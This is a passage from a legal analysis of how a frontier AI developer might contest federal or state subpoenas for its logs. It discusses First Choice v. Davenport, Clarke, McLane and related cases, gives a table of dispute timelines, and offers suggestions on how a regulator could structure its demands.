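In *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), the Supreme Court refused to block a tax summons in advance because the recipients could make the same objections when the government went to court to enforce it. Gorsuch distinguished *Reisman* in *First Choice* partly because the recipients had complained only of a future injury and could get a federal court hearing later, whereas First Choice would have had to start in state court.

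A developer that receives an ordinary demand for logs from the FTC would therefore still have to wait to challenge it in court. It would have a somewhat better argument for suing a state official early, because the state would normally seek enforcement in its own courts. The law firm King & Spalding, in *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), called the ruling a potentially powerful new tool for recipients of subpoenas, especially when a demand burdens speech or association. A company that objects only to the cost of copying its logs cannot show that kind of burden.

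Early injunctions against federal agencies remain rare. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the charity that won the 2021 donor case, called Judge Sooknanan's order against the FTC "almost unheard of" because the agency had not yet asked a court to enforce its demand.

Suing a state official first can also leave a company fighting in two courts. The day after First Choice won, Davenport asked a New Jersey court to lift its pause on the subpoena and decide whether the subpoena was lawful, according to O'Neil's *Defying SCOTUS?* (2026) in the conservative Daily Signal. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026) reported that First Choice went back to federal court in June with a new request for an injunction. The federal court set July 20 as the date to consider it, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's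 Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

A state that expects a federal suit could petition its own court first and then ask the federal judge to abstain. *First Choice* does not address whether that would work. If the state court rules first, the company may also be unable to raise the same constitutional argument in federal court.

### Evidence and appeals

Enforcement hearings are usually short, and the judge often decides the case based on the agency's sworn statement, without hearing witnesses. Under *United States v. Clarke*, a company that wants to question officials must point to specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith.

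The people summoned in *Clarke* did not meet that standard. They said the IRS had summoned them in retaliation for their partnership's refusal to give it more time to assess the partnership's taxes. The Eleventh Circuit let them question the agents based on a bare allegation, but the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2014. Two years later, the Eleventh Circuit held that they were not entitled to question the agents.

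A developer alleging retaliation for its speech would need evidence such as a threatening message or a sudden change in how the agency treated it. If it brings its own lawsuit, it may be able to demand documents and testimony from officials under the normal rules of litigation. But a judge can rule on a request for an injunction before either side has collected much evidence.

The trial judge's decision matters a great deal because appeals courts defer to most of it. In one case, Damiana Ochoa lost her job at a grocery distributor after she returned from maternity leave and failed a strength test three times. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission investigated her sex discrimination complaint and demanded the names and contact details of other employees who had taken the test. A trial judge decided that the agency did not need them yet, but the Ninth Circuit considered the question without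 deferring to the judge and disagreed.

In *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court should overturn a trial judge's decision on whether to enforce an EEOC subpoena only if the judge abused his discretion, for instance by applying the wrong legal test. The Ninth Circuit then ruled for the agency again because the trial judge had asked whether the agency needed the information, when he should have asked only whether it was relevant.

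*McLane* makes it difficult for a developer to overturn on appeal a ruling that its logs are relevant or that the cost of producing them is reasonable. It could also hurt a regulator whose demand a trial judge had narrowed. Appeals courts still decide for themselves what a statute or the First Amendment means, so a developer with a serious speech claim has more reason to appeal than one that only thinks the request is too large.

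An appeal does not automatically suspend an order to produce records. The company has to ask for a stay, and if no court grants one, it must comply or risk contempt. Complying does not always end the case. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a court could still order the IRS to return or destroy tapes it had already received.

### How long a fight can take

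The disputes described above took from eleven months to more than five years:

| Dispute | Date of demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FEC and the Machinists | November 1979 | Enforcement hearing in January 1980; the appeals court refused enforcement in 1981 |
| IRS and the partnership in *Clarke* | Autumn 2010 | Supreme Court ruling in 2014; final appeals court ruling in 2016 |
| New Jersey and First Choice | 2023 | Supreme Court ruling in April 2026; both sides back in lower courts soon afterward |
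| FTC and Media Matters | May 2025 | Injunction in August 2025; the FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026 |

These cases were unusually hard-fought, and many companies settle with the agency before either side goes to court. But a frontier developer can afford a long appeal, and it may benefit more from delay than most companies would. If a dispute over one quarterly summary lasts 18 months, the developer will have filed six more by the end, and it may have replaced the model described in the disputed summary.

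The regulator should therefore ask the developer, when it serves the subpoena, to preserve the logs and the exact version of the model. It should also request records that raise speech issues separately from those that do not. If one demand covers both test scores and political messages, the developer can ask a judge to suspend all of it while the two sides argue about the messages. If the regulator asks for the scores first, the developer needs another reason to withhold them.
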